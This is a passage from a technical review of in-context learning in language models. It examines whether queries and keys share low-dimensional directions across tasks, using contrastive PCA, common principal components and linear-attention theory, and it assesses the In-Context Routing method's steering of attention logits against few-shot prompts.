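The solutions are the top eigenvectors of $C_X-\alpha C_Y$. With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary PCA, and as $\alpha$ grows, the method avoids directions in which the background varies. In one test, Abid and colleagues superimposed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. The leading directions of ordinary PCA reflected the grass and failed to separate the digits, but contrastive PCA separated them with $\alpha=2$ and other grass photographs as the background. Using photographs of bikes or the sky as the background gave similar results, so the background need not match exactly.

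Abid and colleagues suggest, among other options, using data from before a treatment as the background and data from after it as the target. For in-context learning, zero-shot queries would be the background and few-shot queries the target. In the earlier example, ordinary PCA ranked a test-input coordinate with a variance of 9 above a demonstration coordinate with a variance of 1. Zero-shot queries vary just as much along the test-input coordinate, so contrastive PCA gives it a score of $9-9\alpha$, which is lower than the demonstration coordinate's score of 1 when $\alpha$ exceeds 8/9.

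*Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) notes that the user has to choose $\alpha$. Abid and colleagues try 40 values between 0.1 and 1000 and present a few that give clearly different subspaces. When both sets of prompts have the same test inputs, $\alpha=1$ is a natural starting point. Much larger values would discard any direction that zero-shot prompts also use, even one that demonstrations strengthen.

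Contrastive PCA solves only part of the problem. News-topic and movie-review demonstrations may shift the queries differently, and subtracting the zero-shot covariance does not remove these task-specific shifts. It also does not remove the effect of repeating a template, because zero-shot prompts do not repeat one. Shuffled-label prompts would be a better background for removing that effect.

### Common principal components

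A direction's average variance over the pool doesn't reveal whether all the tasks contribute to it. The common principal components model, which Bernhard Flury proposed in 1984, keeps the tasks' variances separate. As *A hierarchical eigenmodel for pooled covariance estimation* (2008) describes it, all the covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors but can have different eigenvalues:

$$C_t = U\Lambda_t U^\top \quad \text{for every task } t.$$

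The running example fits this model exactly. Ignoring noise, the shared direction has a variance of 1 in every task, while each $b_t$ has a variance of 8 in one task and 0 in the others. Ranking directions by their smallest variance across tasks puts the shared one first, even with five tasks.

Real tasks will fit the model only approximately. One can measure the fit by computing $U^\top C_t U$ for every task and checking how close the results are to diagonal. *Unconstrained representation of orthogonal matrices with application to common principle components* (2019) notes that these matrices get closer to diagonal as the model becomes more appropriate.

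The main obstacle is computation. The standard algorithm adjusts the directions two at a time, and 4096 dimensions give 8.4 million pairs. Browne and McNicholas (2013), in *Estimating Common Principal Components in High Dimensions*, timed it on five simulated groups. The standard algorithm took 0.05 seconds in 5 dimensions and 102 seconds in 50. They left it out of the 100-dimensional test because it was too slow, but one of their own algorithms finished that test in 13 seconds. A single head of Llama 2 7B has 128 dimensions, so fitting the model head by head looks feasible.

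A much simpler check is to compute how much of each task's variance the pooled directions explain. *Shared Subspace Models for Multi-Group Covariance Estimation* (2016) did something similar for gene data from seven groups of leukaemia patients. Its shared subspace explained over 60 per cent of the estimated variation along the leading eigenvectors in every group, and over 80 per cent in most. For the Principal ICL Directions, though, a high share of explained variance could be misleading. In the running example, the eight pooled directions can include all five task-specific directions, which together explain 8/9 of the variance in every task, excluding noise, even though none of them is shared.

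### Comparing subspaces and leaving tasks out

Principal angles avoid this problem by comparing tasks directly. Suppose we run PCA on two tasks separately and put the leading directions of each in the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$. The singular values of $U_1^\top U_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces these columns span. The smallest angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Each later angle is between the closest pair perpendicular to the directions already used.

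In the running example, the top two directions of each task are its own direction and the shared one. The angles between any two tasks' subspaces are 0 and 90 degrees, which shows that they share one direction, even though its variance is low. For comparison, two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 4096-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of $8/4096$, or about 0.002. Real queries may overlap more than this for reasons unrelated to demonstrations, so the angles between the tasks' zero-shot subspaces would be a stricter baseline.

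To combine more than two tasks, one can average the projections onto their subspaces,

$$\bar P = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{t=1}^{D} U_tU_t^\top,$$

and take the top eigenvectors of $\bar P$. A direction that lies in every task's subspace has an eigenvalue of 1, and one that lies in a single subspace and is perpendicular to the others has $1/D$. With five tasks these are 1 and 0.2, however large $\gamma$ is. A direction that only CSQA and PIQA have in common would get 0.4.

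Yang and Ma prove that, without noise, this procedure recovers the shared subspace exactly if the task-specific subspaces have no direction in common. In *Personalized PCA*, Shi and Al Kontar (2022) rely on the same condition for a method that fits the shared and task-specific directions jointly and keeps them perpendicular.

A disadvantage of separate PCAs is that each task must have enough prompts to reveal the shared direction through the noise. In *Stacked SVD or SVD stacked?*, Baharav, Nicol and colleagues (2025) derive detection thresholds for large samples with many dimensions. In the notation used here, PCA on $n$ prompts can detect a direction only if its variance exceeds $\sigma^2\sqrt{d/n}$. With 4096 dimensions, the threshold is $0.91\sigma^2$ for a task with 5,000 prompts and $0.37\sigma^2$ for the pool of 30,000. Baharav and colleagues prove that optimally weighted pooling works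 better than optimally weighted separate analyses if the tasks vary only along shared directions. If the tasks' subspaces are strongly misaligned, separate analyses generally work better.

For language models, this disadvantage is easy to overcome by generating more prompts. With 30,000 prompts per task, the separate analyses would have the same threshold as the current pool. Adding prompts would not stop pooled PCA from ranking a strong task-specific direction above a weak shared one.

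The most direct test of generality is to leave out one task, extract the directions $U_{-t}$ from the others, and measure how much of the missing task's variance they explain:

$$R_t = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(U_{-t}^\top C_t U_{-t})}{\mathrm{tr}(C_t)}.$$

In the five-task example without noise, eight directions extracted from all five tasks explain all of each task's variance. When one task is left out, directions from the other four explain only a ninth of its variance, the part along the shared direction. Related tasks should be left out together, because otherwise PIQA could supply the lettered-answer direction for CSQA. Li and colleagues compared extraction from three tasks with extraction from five, but they measured the steered model's accuracy, which also depends on the network that learns to weight the directions.

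## Do queries and keys use the same few dimensions across tasks?

Better statistics can find shared directions only if a model has them. We have a theoretical reason to expect training to produce them, which is clearest in a model small enough to solve by hand.

### What training rewards in a simple model

Suppose each task is a linear function with its own weight vector $w$. A prompt contains $n$ demonstrations, each with an input $x_i$ and its answer $y_i = w^\top x_i$, followed by a test input $x$ whose correct answer is $w^\top x$. Each input is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers.

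The model is one head of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. Its query comes from the test input, its keys come from the demonstrations' inputs, and its values are their answers. If $W = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the merged query-key matrix, the head predicts

$$\hat y = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x^\top W x_i)\,y_i = x^\top W h, \qquad h = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

The vector $h$ equals $w$ on average, but it is a noisy estimate because a finite set of random inputs covers some directions better than others.

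Because the test input is standard normal, the expected squared error is $E\lVert w-Wh\rVert^2$. The best $W$ is therefore the one that predicts $w$ from $h$ by linear regression:

$$W = E[wh^\top]\,\big(E[hh^\top]\big)^{-1}.$$

Let $S$ now stand for the covariance matrix of the weight vectors, which have mean zero. For a given $w$, the average of $h$ is $w$, so $E[wh^\top] = S$. For the other factor, write $h = \frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top w$, which makes $hh^\top$ a sum over pairs of demonstrations. Each of the $n(n-1)$ pairs of different demonstrations contributes $S$ on average. Each of the $n$ pairs of a demonstration with itself contributes $2S + (\mathrm{tr}\,S)I$. Dividing the total by $n^2$ gives

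$$E[hh^\top] = \Big(1+\frac1n\Big)S + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,S}{n}I, \qquad W = S\left(\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)S + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,S}{n}I\right)^{-1}.$$

This $W$ has the same eigenvectors as $S$. $h$ contains only noise along a direction that no task uses, and $W$ multiplies that noise by zero.

Now suppose the tasks use only $r$ of the $d$ dimensions, with variance 1 along each. Then $S$ is the projection $P$ onto those dimensions, its trace is $r$, and

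$$W = \frac{n}{n+r+1}\,P.$$

With 20 demonstrations and $r=5$, the factor is $20/26 = 0.77$. With $r=100$ it falls to $20/121 = 0.17$, because the noise from the extra dimensions makes the head shrink its estimate much more. The remaining error, as a share of the variance of the correct answers, is one minus this factor. If the inputs have 100 dimensions and the tasks use five, a head that matches only along those five leaves an error of 23 per cent, while a head that matches along all 100 leaves 83 per cent. Training therefore strongly favours confining query-key matching to the dimensions that the tasks use.

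A low-rank query-key matrix $W$ shows that the tasks together occupy few dimensions, but the tasks may not share all of them, because $W$ depends on the tasks only through their covariance. For example, every task in one family could mix all five dimensions, while each task in another family uses just one of the five, chosen at random, with a weight of $\sqrt5$ or $-\sqrt5$. Both families have the same covariance and therefore the same best $W$, even though each dimension matters to only a fifth of the tasks in the second family.

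Directions that many tasks use get somewhat more weight. Suppose five equally common groups of tasks share one direction, and each group also has one of its own. If the variance within a group is 1 along both of its directions, $S$ has an eigenvalue of 1 for the shared direction and 0.2 for each of the five others. With 20 demonstrations, $W$ multiplies the shared component by 0.87 and the others by 0.65.

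The difference between shared and unshared directions is larger during training. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, analysed a linear-attention head that learns from two groups of tasks that share some directions. The shared directions have twice the variance of the others because both groups use them, so the head learns them first. In a simulation with six shared and four unshared directions, the unshared ones stayed close to their starting values until the head had learned the shared ones. But in this analysis, which assumes very long prompts, the finished head gives all ten directions the same weight, so the order of learning would not show up in a fully trained model.

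### How many tasks reveal the subspace?

The derivation assumes that the head trains on unlimited tasks. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) analyzes a head trained on a fixed number of distinct tasks, all from one low-dimensional subspace. If there are more tasks than the subspace has dimensions and the training prompts are long, the head learns the procedure above, which computes $h$ and projects it onto the subspace.

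The table gives errors for an example with 100-dimensional inputs, 50 training tasks, 40,000 training prompts and 400 demonstrations in each test prompt. The errors are calculated from the formulas, which hold in the limit of many dimensions and very long training prompts. A head that always answers zero would have an error of 1.

| Dimensions of the subspace | Training tasks | New tasks from the subspace | New tasks from all 100 dimensions |
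|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 90 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Fifty training tasks are enough for the head to learn a 10-dimensional subspace, but not a 90-dimensional one. In the 10-dimensional case, the head does as well on new tasks from the subspace as on the ones it trained on. However, the head that learned the smallest subspace is almost useless on tasks outside it.

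Noise in the prompts helps the head specialise. As $n$ grows, the term $(\mathrm{tr}\,S/n)I$ vanishes and $h$ stays inside the subspace, so the training data no longer determine what $W$ does outside it. To imitate this limit, Takanami and colleagues trained a head on perfect estimates of $w$. On ordinary test prompts, this head did worse than heads trained on finite sets of demonstrations. Common structure in the tasks is therefore not enough to produce a low-rank $W$; the head must also lose accuracy during training when it matches along the wrong directions.

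### Which new tasks benefit?

The same calculation gives the error on a task that the head has never seen. If $W = cP$ with $c = n/(n+r+1)$, and the new weight vector makes an angle $\theta$ with the subspace, the error as a share of the variance of the answers is

$$(1-c)\cos^2\theta + \Big(1+\frac{c^2r}{n}\Big)\sin^2\theta.$$

With five dimensions and 20 demonstrations, the error is 23 per cent anywhere inside the subspace and 69 per cent at 45 degrees to it. At a right angle it is 115 per cent, which is worse than always answering zero.

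A head can do well on tasks inside the subspace even if nothing like them occurred in training. If half the training tasks lie along one direction and half along a perpendicular one, the head does equally well on a task halfway between them. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that a head trained on tasks from several subspaces can handle tasks at all angles between them, including combinations that had zero probability in training. If the training tasks come from a single low-dimensional Gaussian, the error depends on the angle between the training tasks' subspace and the new tasks' subspace. They also report that the results hold for transformers with the GPT-2 architecture.

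This theory gives a different reason for using diverse source tasks than the one behind the Principal ICL Directions. Li and colleagues consider task-specific directions unwanted and expect pooling to dilute them. In the linear model, those directions are useful because they widen the span within which new tasks can benefit. If language models behave similarly, a set that includes some task-specific directions might transfer better than one limited to directions shared by all the source tasks.

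### From linear regression to language models

Common structure also helps models that are not linear. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, trained one transformer on quadratic functions of five variables, a family with 21 dimensions. They trained another on a hidden two-dimensional subfamily and tested both on that subfamily. With four demonstrations, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first transformer and 0.08 for the second. With 20, the errors were 0.27 and 0.02. The second transformer must have stored the common structure, but these errors don't show whether it did so in its queries and keys or elsewhere in the network.

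Takanami and colleagues repeated their linear experiment with a single layer of softmax attention. Errors on training tasks and on new tasks from the subspace again fell as the subspace shrank, but without a sharp transition. On tasks from outside the subspace, the model did worse than guessing.

These models are still very different from a language model. They are trained only on in-context learning, and their inputs vary equally in all directions, whereas text varies far more in some directions than in others, for many reasons unrelated to demonstrations. It is also unclear what would correspond to a weight vector in sentiment classification or commonsense questions, so nobody can yet say whether such tasks lie in a common low-dimensional space.

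The linear model also doesn't match the extraction used for In-Context Routing, because the model's query depends only on the test input. The shared subspace is a property of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so PCA on queries from zero-shot prompts would find it just as well. The theory therefore supports the idea of shared directions in query-key matching, but not the idea that demonstrations shift queries along them. Demonstrations could shift queries this way in a deep network, because earlier layers can move information from the demonstrations to the last token before a later layer computes its query.

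### Low rank in ordinary text

Measurements in trained language models show that queries and keys occupy fewer dimensions than they could. Most come from research on saving memory or computation and use ordinary text.

In *Loki*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran 11 language models on three collections of English text, from Wikipedia, web pages and books, and did PCA on each head's keys separately. In the models with 128-dimensional keys, it took about 80 directions on average to explain 90 per cent of the variance, compared with 116 if the variance were the same in every direction. Keys in early layers generally needed fewer directions than those in later layers, and rotary position encoding raised the number in most models.

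The number of directions was similar for all three collections, but a head could still use 80 dimensions for Wikipedia and a partly different 80 for novels. Better evidence comes from the method that Singhania and colleagues built on this finding. It projects queries and keys onto the leading quarter of the principal directions, uses the projections to select the quarter of earlier tokens that seem most relevant, and computes exact attention over those tokens only. The models performed about equally well whichever collection the directions were computed from.

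For Llama 2 7B, the selected tokens were nearly the same as those the full vectors would have selected. Of the tokens in at least one of the two selections, about 90% were in both. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 5.11 to 5.20. With the chat version of the model, the best setting did at least as well as full attention on the few-shot tasks in LongBench, a benchmark for long prompts. Directions from ordinary text are apparently good enough to select the relevant tokens in few-shot prompts too. But the final attention weights still used all 128 dimensions, so a few-shot prompt could depend on finer distinctions outside the leading directions.

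In these experiments, directions extracted from Llama 3 8B's keys after the rotation raised perplexity from about 5 to over 10, while directions extracted before the rotation did not cause such a jump. The results for Mistral 7B were similar. Singhania and colleagues suggest that PCA on rotated keys picks up the positions of tokens in the sample text.

Heads also resemble one another. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well linear regression can predict a head's key for a token from other heads' keys for the same token. On web text, a single other head explained a median of 57 per cent of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B. The best five heads together explained 76 per cent on average, and often more than 85 per cent on mathematics problems. Queries and values also became more predictable as the regression included more heads.

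In a randomly initialised copy of the model, one head's keys explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in another's on average. The predictability must therefore come from training, which could cause it in two ways. Training could make the key matrices more alike, or it could make the residual stream vary mostly along a few directions, so that even unrelated key matrices would produce predictable keys. The random copy differs from the trained model in both respects, so comparing the two cannot separate these explanations. Feeding the trained model's residual stream through random key matrices could separate them.

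There is some direct evidence that the matrices become more alike. In checkpoints of OLMo 2, the overlap between the key matrices within a layer grew throughout training. The overlap between query matrices grew more slowly, and the overlap between value matrices changed little.

If the relations between heads were entirely general, regressions fitted on one kind of text would work on any other. The experiments tested this in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by discarding half the keys and values and reconstructing them from the rest. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

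| Text used to fit the regressions | GSM8K (maths) | HumanEval (code) | MMLU-Pro (psychology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing discarded | 75.4 | 58.4 | 57.5 |
| Maths | 71.0 | 20.1 | 52.9 |
| Code | 67.8 | 39.6 | 52.3 |
| Psychology | 62.3 | 12.8 | 57.4 |

Accuracy on psychology questions hardly depends on which data the regressions were fitted on, but accuracy on code depends on it heavily. Replacing only the keys with reconstructions lowered average accuracy on a set of maths tests from 36.8 to 34.8 per cent, while replacing only the values lowered it to 32.5 per cent. Even with regressions fitted on psychology questions, replacing only the keys preserved about 92 per cent of the original maths accuracy. The relations among keys are thus fairly general, and more so than those among values.

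None of this is specific to in-context learning, which makes overlap between few-shot tasks harder to interpret. Two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional head have an average squared cosine of $8/128 = 0.06$. If both lie within the same 80 dimensions that the head uses for all text, the average rises to 0.10. The variance is also uneven within those 80 dimensions. If a few of them dominate in all text, PCA could return almost the same eight directions for every task, with or without demonstrations.

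### A countdown that several tasks share

Stronger evidence comes from heads that use specific information from earlier in the prompt. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. When asked for a "10-word sentence", the model stores the length at the token "-word". Three heads in layer 18, which all use the same key head, read the length from that token. Their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length.

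This task has no demonstrations, but a second task comes close to in-context learning. The prompt contains two random strings of equal length, followed by a third string, and the model predicts that the third will be about as long as the others. Since the prompt never states the length, the model has to infer it from the examples.

To locate this information, Dunefsky and colleagues used prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters. At the closing delimiters of the first two strings, they replaced the model's activations with those from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. Much like the labels in a classification prompt, the delimiters therefore hold information inferred from the examples, which later tokens retrieve through attention.

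The keys for length are similar across tasks. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the key at "-word" with the keys at the closing delimiters of random strings and of DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the length in another kind whose key was most similar. The matched lengths were almost linearly related, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. Converting between them requires a scaling factor because length is measured in words in one task and in characters in another.

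In the random-string prompts, Dunefsky and colleagues subtracted the mean from the queries and keys and projected both onto their first three principal components. The keys for different target lengths lay along a curve, and the queries for different positions in the string lay along a similar curve. A query was generally most similar to the key whose length matched its position, although in one of the three heads the most similar key was for a somewhat longer length. An earlier study had found the same arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it helps the model break lines at a fixed width.

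Of the measurements in this section, this one comes closest to showing shared directions in query-key matching. It covers both queries and keys on several tasks, at least one of which requires the model to learn from examples. But the causal test replaced everything at the delimiters, so the evidence that the common part of the keys is what matters is still observational.

To look for other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from the output of layer 18's attention and ran them on 10,000 text samples and 5,000 conversations. The probes responded near the ends of tweets, cryptographic hashes and table cells, and while the model wrote haikus. The researchers picked these examples by hand from the strongest responses, so the examples show a wide range of uses but not how common they are.

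The mechanism also handles only one quantity, remaining length, and does so through one of the model's 640 key heads. It would not help with sentiment or news topics. PCA on the joined keys of a whole layer could easily miss it, since it occupies only part of one head. If in-context learning relies on many specialised mechanisms like this, each shared by a different group of tasks, then no small set of directions would serve them all.

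### Directions that many heads share

Other studies have used a single task, copying, to find directions common to many heads. Induction heads do the copying, and each must read from the part of the residual stream where an earlier head wrote the information it needs. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, proposed that many such pairs of heads share one subspace, which they call a bridge.

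In the first experiment, a small transformer with one attention head in each of its two layers was trained to continue repeated sequences. After about 2,000 training steps, its error on unfamiliar sequences dropped sharply. At the same point, the leading directions that the first head writes to became aligned with those that the second head reads from.

For pretrained language models, they combined the query-key matrices of about seven induction heads and extracted the leading directions on the key side. They kept 50 directions for GPT-2 and a twentieth of the residual stream's dimensions for the other models, or about 205 of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. They then edited a quarter of all heads so that the keys could use only these directions. Accuracy at copying a repeated random sequence fell slightly after this edit, but it fell drastically when they instead removed these directions and kept all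 the others.

Another experiment supports the idea that induction heads use the same subspace. Swapping query-key matrices among these heads changed the predictions only slightly, while replacing them with matrices from other, randomly chosen heads damaged the predictions much more.

These causal results about query-key matching are more informative than a measurement of variance, but their connection with few-shot tasks is less direct. Song and colleagues also tested classification prompts with arbitrary symbols in place of the category names. Switching off 50 induction heads reduced accuracy on these prompts much more than switching off 50 random heads, but it had little effect when the categories kept their ordinary names. The bridge may therefore matter for tasks like the foo/bar example, where the model must take the labels from the prompt. But Song and colleagues tested the subspace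 itself only on copying, and 205 directions are many more than the eight that In-Context Routing keeps.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for a much smaller subspace, using mainly the model's weights. The method, reader-writer PCA, takes every head's query, key, value and output matrices, together with the matrices that connect the residual stream to the model's input and output. Let $X$ be one of these matrices, arranged so that its columns are directions in the residual stream. Reader-writer PCA computes the eigenvectors of

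$$M = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top)}.$$

Dividing by the trace gives every matrix the same total influence, so a direction ranks highly if many heads read from it or write to it. This prevents large heads from dominating the result, as they can in PCA on joined queries or keys.

From the ten leading directions, Wang chose the two most strongly tied to a token's position compared with its identity, reasoning that copying requires positional information. For models with rotary encoding, this step also uses some activations. Wang then deleted the two directions from the residual stream at every layer and measured how much better the model predicted a block of 128 random tokens the second time it appeared. The table shows the share of this improvement that the deletion removed, with the increase in loss on ordinary text in brackets (in nats, the natural-log unit of loss). Activation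 PCA deletes the two leading principal directions of the residual stream on natural text.

| Model | Reader-writer PCA | Activation PCA | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92.3% (+1.6) | 87.4% (+7.0) | 0.2% (+0.1) |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% (+1.3) | 86.6% (+3.4) | 0.1% (+0.0) |
| Pythia 160M | 95.8% (+8.1) | 42.0% (+3.8) | 3.0% (+0.2) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5% (+8.6) | 84.5% (+8.2) | 0.2% (+0.0) |

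The comparison with random directions shows that not every deletion has this effect. But the damage extends well beyond copying. An increase of 8.6 nats divides the typical probability of the correct next word by about 5,400, so Pythia 6.9B can barely predict text after the deletion. Its failure to copy is therefore not good evidence that the directions specialise in copying. The damage is more selective in GPT-2, although an increase of 1.3 nats still divides that probability by almost four. The deletion also affects everything that reads from the residual stream, including the values, so it doesn't isolate query-key matching.

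Wang also deleted the two directions with the largest eigenvalues in Pythia 160M, chosen without regard to position. This destroyed only 46 per cent of the improvement, less than half as much as deleting the two positional directions. Ranking directions by size therefore identified the ones that the most heads shared, but not the ones that copying depended on most.

None of these studies compared a model's principal query and key directions across a range of few-shot tasks with its directions on other text. Contrastive PCA could make that comparison, but a simpler test would be to extract eight directions per layer from Wikipedia text, in the same way as the Principal ICL Directions, and measure how much of the variance in few-shot queries and keys each set explains. If the Wikipedia directions explained nearly as much as the Principal ICL Directions, the overlap between tasks would mostly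 reflect how the model represents text in general.

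## Does steering attention along these directions reproduce in-context learning?

Even if tasks share directions, steering a model along them may not improve its answers. The main test of this is In-Context Routing, which steers attention on zero-shot prompts along the Principal ICL Directions (PIDs). Li and colleagues compare its accuracy with that of ordinary zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

### The correction to the logits

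Let $Q$ and $K$ be the $T \times d$ matrices of joined queries and keys that one layer computes for a zero-shot prompt of $T$ tokens. In-Context Routing projects both onto the layer's PIDs and computes

$$\Delta A = (QU_q)\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\,(KU_k)^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ contains one weight for each of the eight pairs of directions. Every head $h$ in the layer adds this matrix to its own logits $A^h$, scaled by a gate $\gamma_h$ between 0 and 1:

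$$\tilde A^h = A^h + \gamma_h\,\Delta A.$$

The softmax and the weighted sum of values then proceed as usual. If $u_m$ and $w_m$ are the $m$-th columns of $U_q$ and $U_k$, the correction for the joined query $q_i$ and the joined key $k_j$ is

$$\gamma_h\sum_{m=1}^{8}\alpha_m\,(u_m^\top q_i)(w_m^\top k_j).$$

This has the form of a dot product, so the method in effect gives each head eight extra coordinates for matching queries with keys.

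Suppose a token attends to three tokens with equal logits, so each gets a third of the attention. Its query has a projection of 2 on one query direction, and the three keys have projections of 1, 0 and 0 on the paired key direction. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, the correction to the first token's logit is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.8$. The first token's share of the attention rises from 33 to 53 per cent.

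The ordinary dot product is divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (11.3 in Llama 2 7B), but the correction is not, so a product along a PID can count up to eleven times as much as an equally large product in the ordinary logit.

### The router and its training

A small network called the router sets $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ separately for each test input. MiniLM, a small text encoder, turns the input into a sentence embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning. One branch of the router maps the embedding to the weights $\alpha$, using tanh to keep them between −1 and 1, and another branch produces the gates $\gamma$. In Llama 2 7B the correction applies only to the last 11 of the 32 layers, so 88 weights and 352 gates determine how the model's attention changes.

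Training adjusts the router and leaves the language model, the encoder and the PIDs fixed. It uses 25,000 labelled inputs, 5,000 from the training split of each of the five source datasets, in prompts without demonstrations. The router sees each input twice, in batches of four, which makes 12,500 updates. The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + 0.01\,\mathcal L_{\text{conf}} + 0.001\,\mathcal L_{\text{spar}} + 0.02\,\mathcal L_{\text{gate}}.$$

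- $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the correct answer.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{conf}}$ penalises the router when the steered model is less certain than the unsteered one. It equals the increase in the entropy of the model's prediction, or zero if the entropy falls.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{spar}}$ is the average absolute size of the weights $\alpha$, with a larger penalty in later layers.
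- $\mathcal L_{\text{gate}}$ is the average size of the gates.

The confidence term applies even when the unsteered model is confidently wrong. If that model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, moving both to 0.5 adds 0.37 to $\mathcal L_{\text{conf}}$, whichever answer is correct.

None of the four terms compares the steered model with the same model given a few-shot prompt. The router can learn any change in attention that produces correct answers, so it could succeed without reproducing any of the effects of demonstrations. LIVE, one of the methods Li and colleagues compare against, instead trains vectors to make the model's outputs on a zero-shot prompt match its outputs on a few-shot prompt.

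### Why change the logits?

Li and colleagues chose the logits because they think the general part of ICL lies in how the model selects information from its prompt. A vector added after attention cannot change that selection in the same layer. They also object that a vector of fixed size can hold only limited information, and that a new model or new knowledge requires new vectors.

Some of these objections also apply to In-Context Routing. Its 440 weights and gates are a fixed-size summary too, and each new language model needs its own PIDs and its own trained router. Its possible advantage is that a single router serves many tasks.

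Changing logits also has a limit that adding vectors does not. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiFICL*, derive the exact effect of demonstrations on the output of one attention head. For a given query, let $Z_D$ be the sum of the exponentiated logits over the demonstration tokens and $Z_T$ the same sum over the tokens of the test input. The output is

$$\frac{Z_T}{Z_D+Z_T}\,o_T + \frac{Z_D}{Z_D+Z_T}\,o_D,$$

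where $o_T$ is the output from the test input's tokens alone and $o_D$ is the weighted average of the demonstrations' values. If the demonstrations get 60 per cent of the attention, their values make up 60 per cent of this mixture. A logit correction can change $o_T$ by reweighting the test input's tokens, but a zero-shot prompt contains no demonstration values from which to form $o_D$.

In-Context Routing receives no demonstrations of a new task in any form, so it could do no better than chance on the foo/bar task introduced earlier. At best, it can reproduce the part of ICL that brings out what a model already knows. All twelve of its test datasets have answers with familiar meanings.

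### Results on twelve datasets

Li and colleagues tested the five in-domain source datasets, plus three near and four far out-of-domain datasets. The near ones are SST-5 and MR, which cover sentiment, and MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences paraphrase each other. The far ones are CB, which tests whether one text follows from another, COPA, CREAK, and AI2SciE, a set of school science questions.

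They compared In-Context Routing with I2CL, LIVE and M2IV, three methods that calibrate or train vectors. A different group, Li and colleagues, introduced I2CL in *Implicit In-context Learning*. M2IV adds trained vectors to the outputs of both the attention and the feed-forward layers. It had the highest average accuracy of the three on every model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Method | In-domain | Near | Far | All twelve |
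|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Zero-shot | 55.4 | 47.5 | 46.8 | 50.5 |
| | Few-shot | 75.7 | 68.1 | 54.8 | 66.8 |
| | M2IV | 67.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 56.9 |
| | In-Context Routing | 67.7 | 57.3 | 52.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Zero-shot | 68.6 | 56.1 | 86.0 | 71.3 |
| | Few-shot | 82.3 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 77.5 |
| | M2IV | 80.7 | 57.9 | 84.1 | 76.2 |
| | In-Context Routing | 81.3 | 68.0 | 88.0 | 80.2 |
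| Llama 3.1 8B | Zero-shot | 66.9 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| | Few-shot | 76.0 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| | M2IV | 73.7 | 61.5 | 55.2 | 64.5 |
| | In-Context Routing | 76.7 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

In-Context Routing beat the zero-shot prompt in all 36 combinations of model and dataset, including the 21 outside its training domains. Many of the gains are small, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance. M2IV fell below the zero-shot prompt in eight combinations, but on the source datasets it was within a point of In-Context Routing on two of the three models, so most of the advantage of changing logits appears on new tasks.

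The comparison with vector methods on new tasks may not be entirely fair. Li and colleagues say in an appendix that these methods cannot be applied directly to the out-of-domain datasets because they need labelled demonstrations from the target task, yet the main table includes out-of-domain scores for three of them.

The few-shot prompts also differ between the columns. For the source datasets, the demonstrations come from the same dataset as the test input. For the other seven, Li and colleagues used the mixed prompts described earlier, which contain no example of the target task. Most of In-Context Routing's lead over few-shot prompts on Qwen2.5 7B is over these mixed prompts. The lead comes from two datasets, MR (89.4 against 70.2 per cent) and CREAK (79.2 against 59.7 per cent). On the other ten, few-shot prompts average 80.0 per cent and In-Context Routing averages 79.4.

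Two datasets, SST-2 and MR, also account for more than half of Qwen2.5 7B's total gain over zero-shot prompts. Accuracy rose from 54.0 to 91.0 per cent on SST-2 and from 64.4 to 89.4 per cent on MR. With a zero-shot prompt, the model did little better than guessing between "negative" and "positive" on SST-2, but its much higher accuracy with steering or demonstrations shows that it can recognise sentiment.

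The gain on MR is weak evidence for reuse on new tasks, because MR has the same template and labels as SST-2. SST-2's sentences also come from the corpus behind MR, so some MR test items may be among the 5,000 SST-2 inputs used to train the router.

### Does the method help where demonstrations help?

If In-Context Routing reproduces ICL, its gains should be largest on the datasets where real demonstrations help most. Woo and colleagues ran this kind of test on Attention-Patching, their method for predicting the effect of demonstrations on attention outputs. Across twelve datasets, the method's gain over the zero-shot prompt correlated with the gain from a few-shot prompt, with coefficients between 0.85 and 0.998 on five models.

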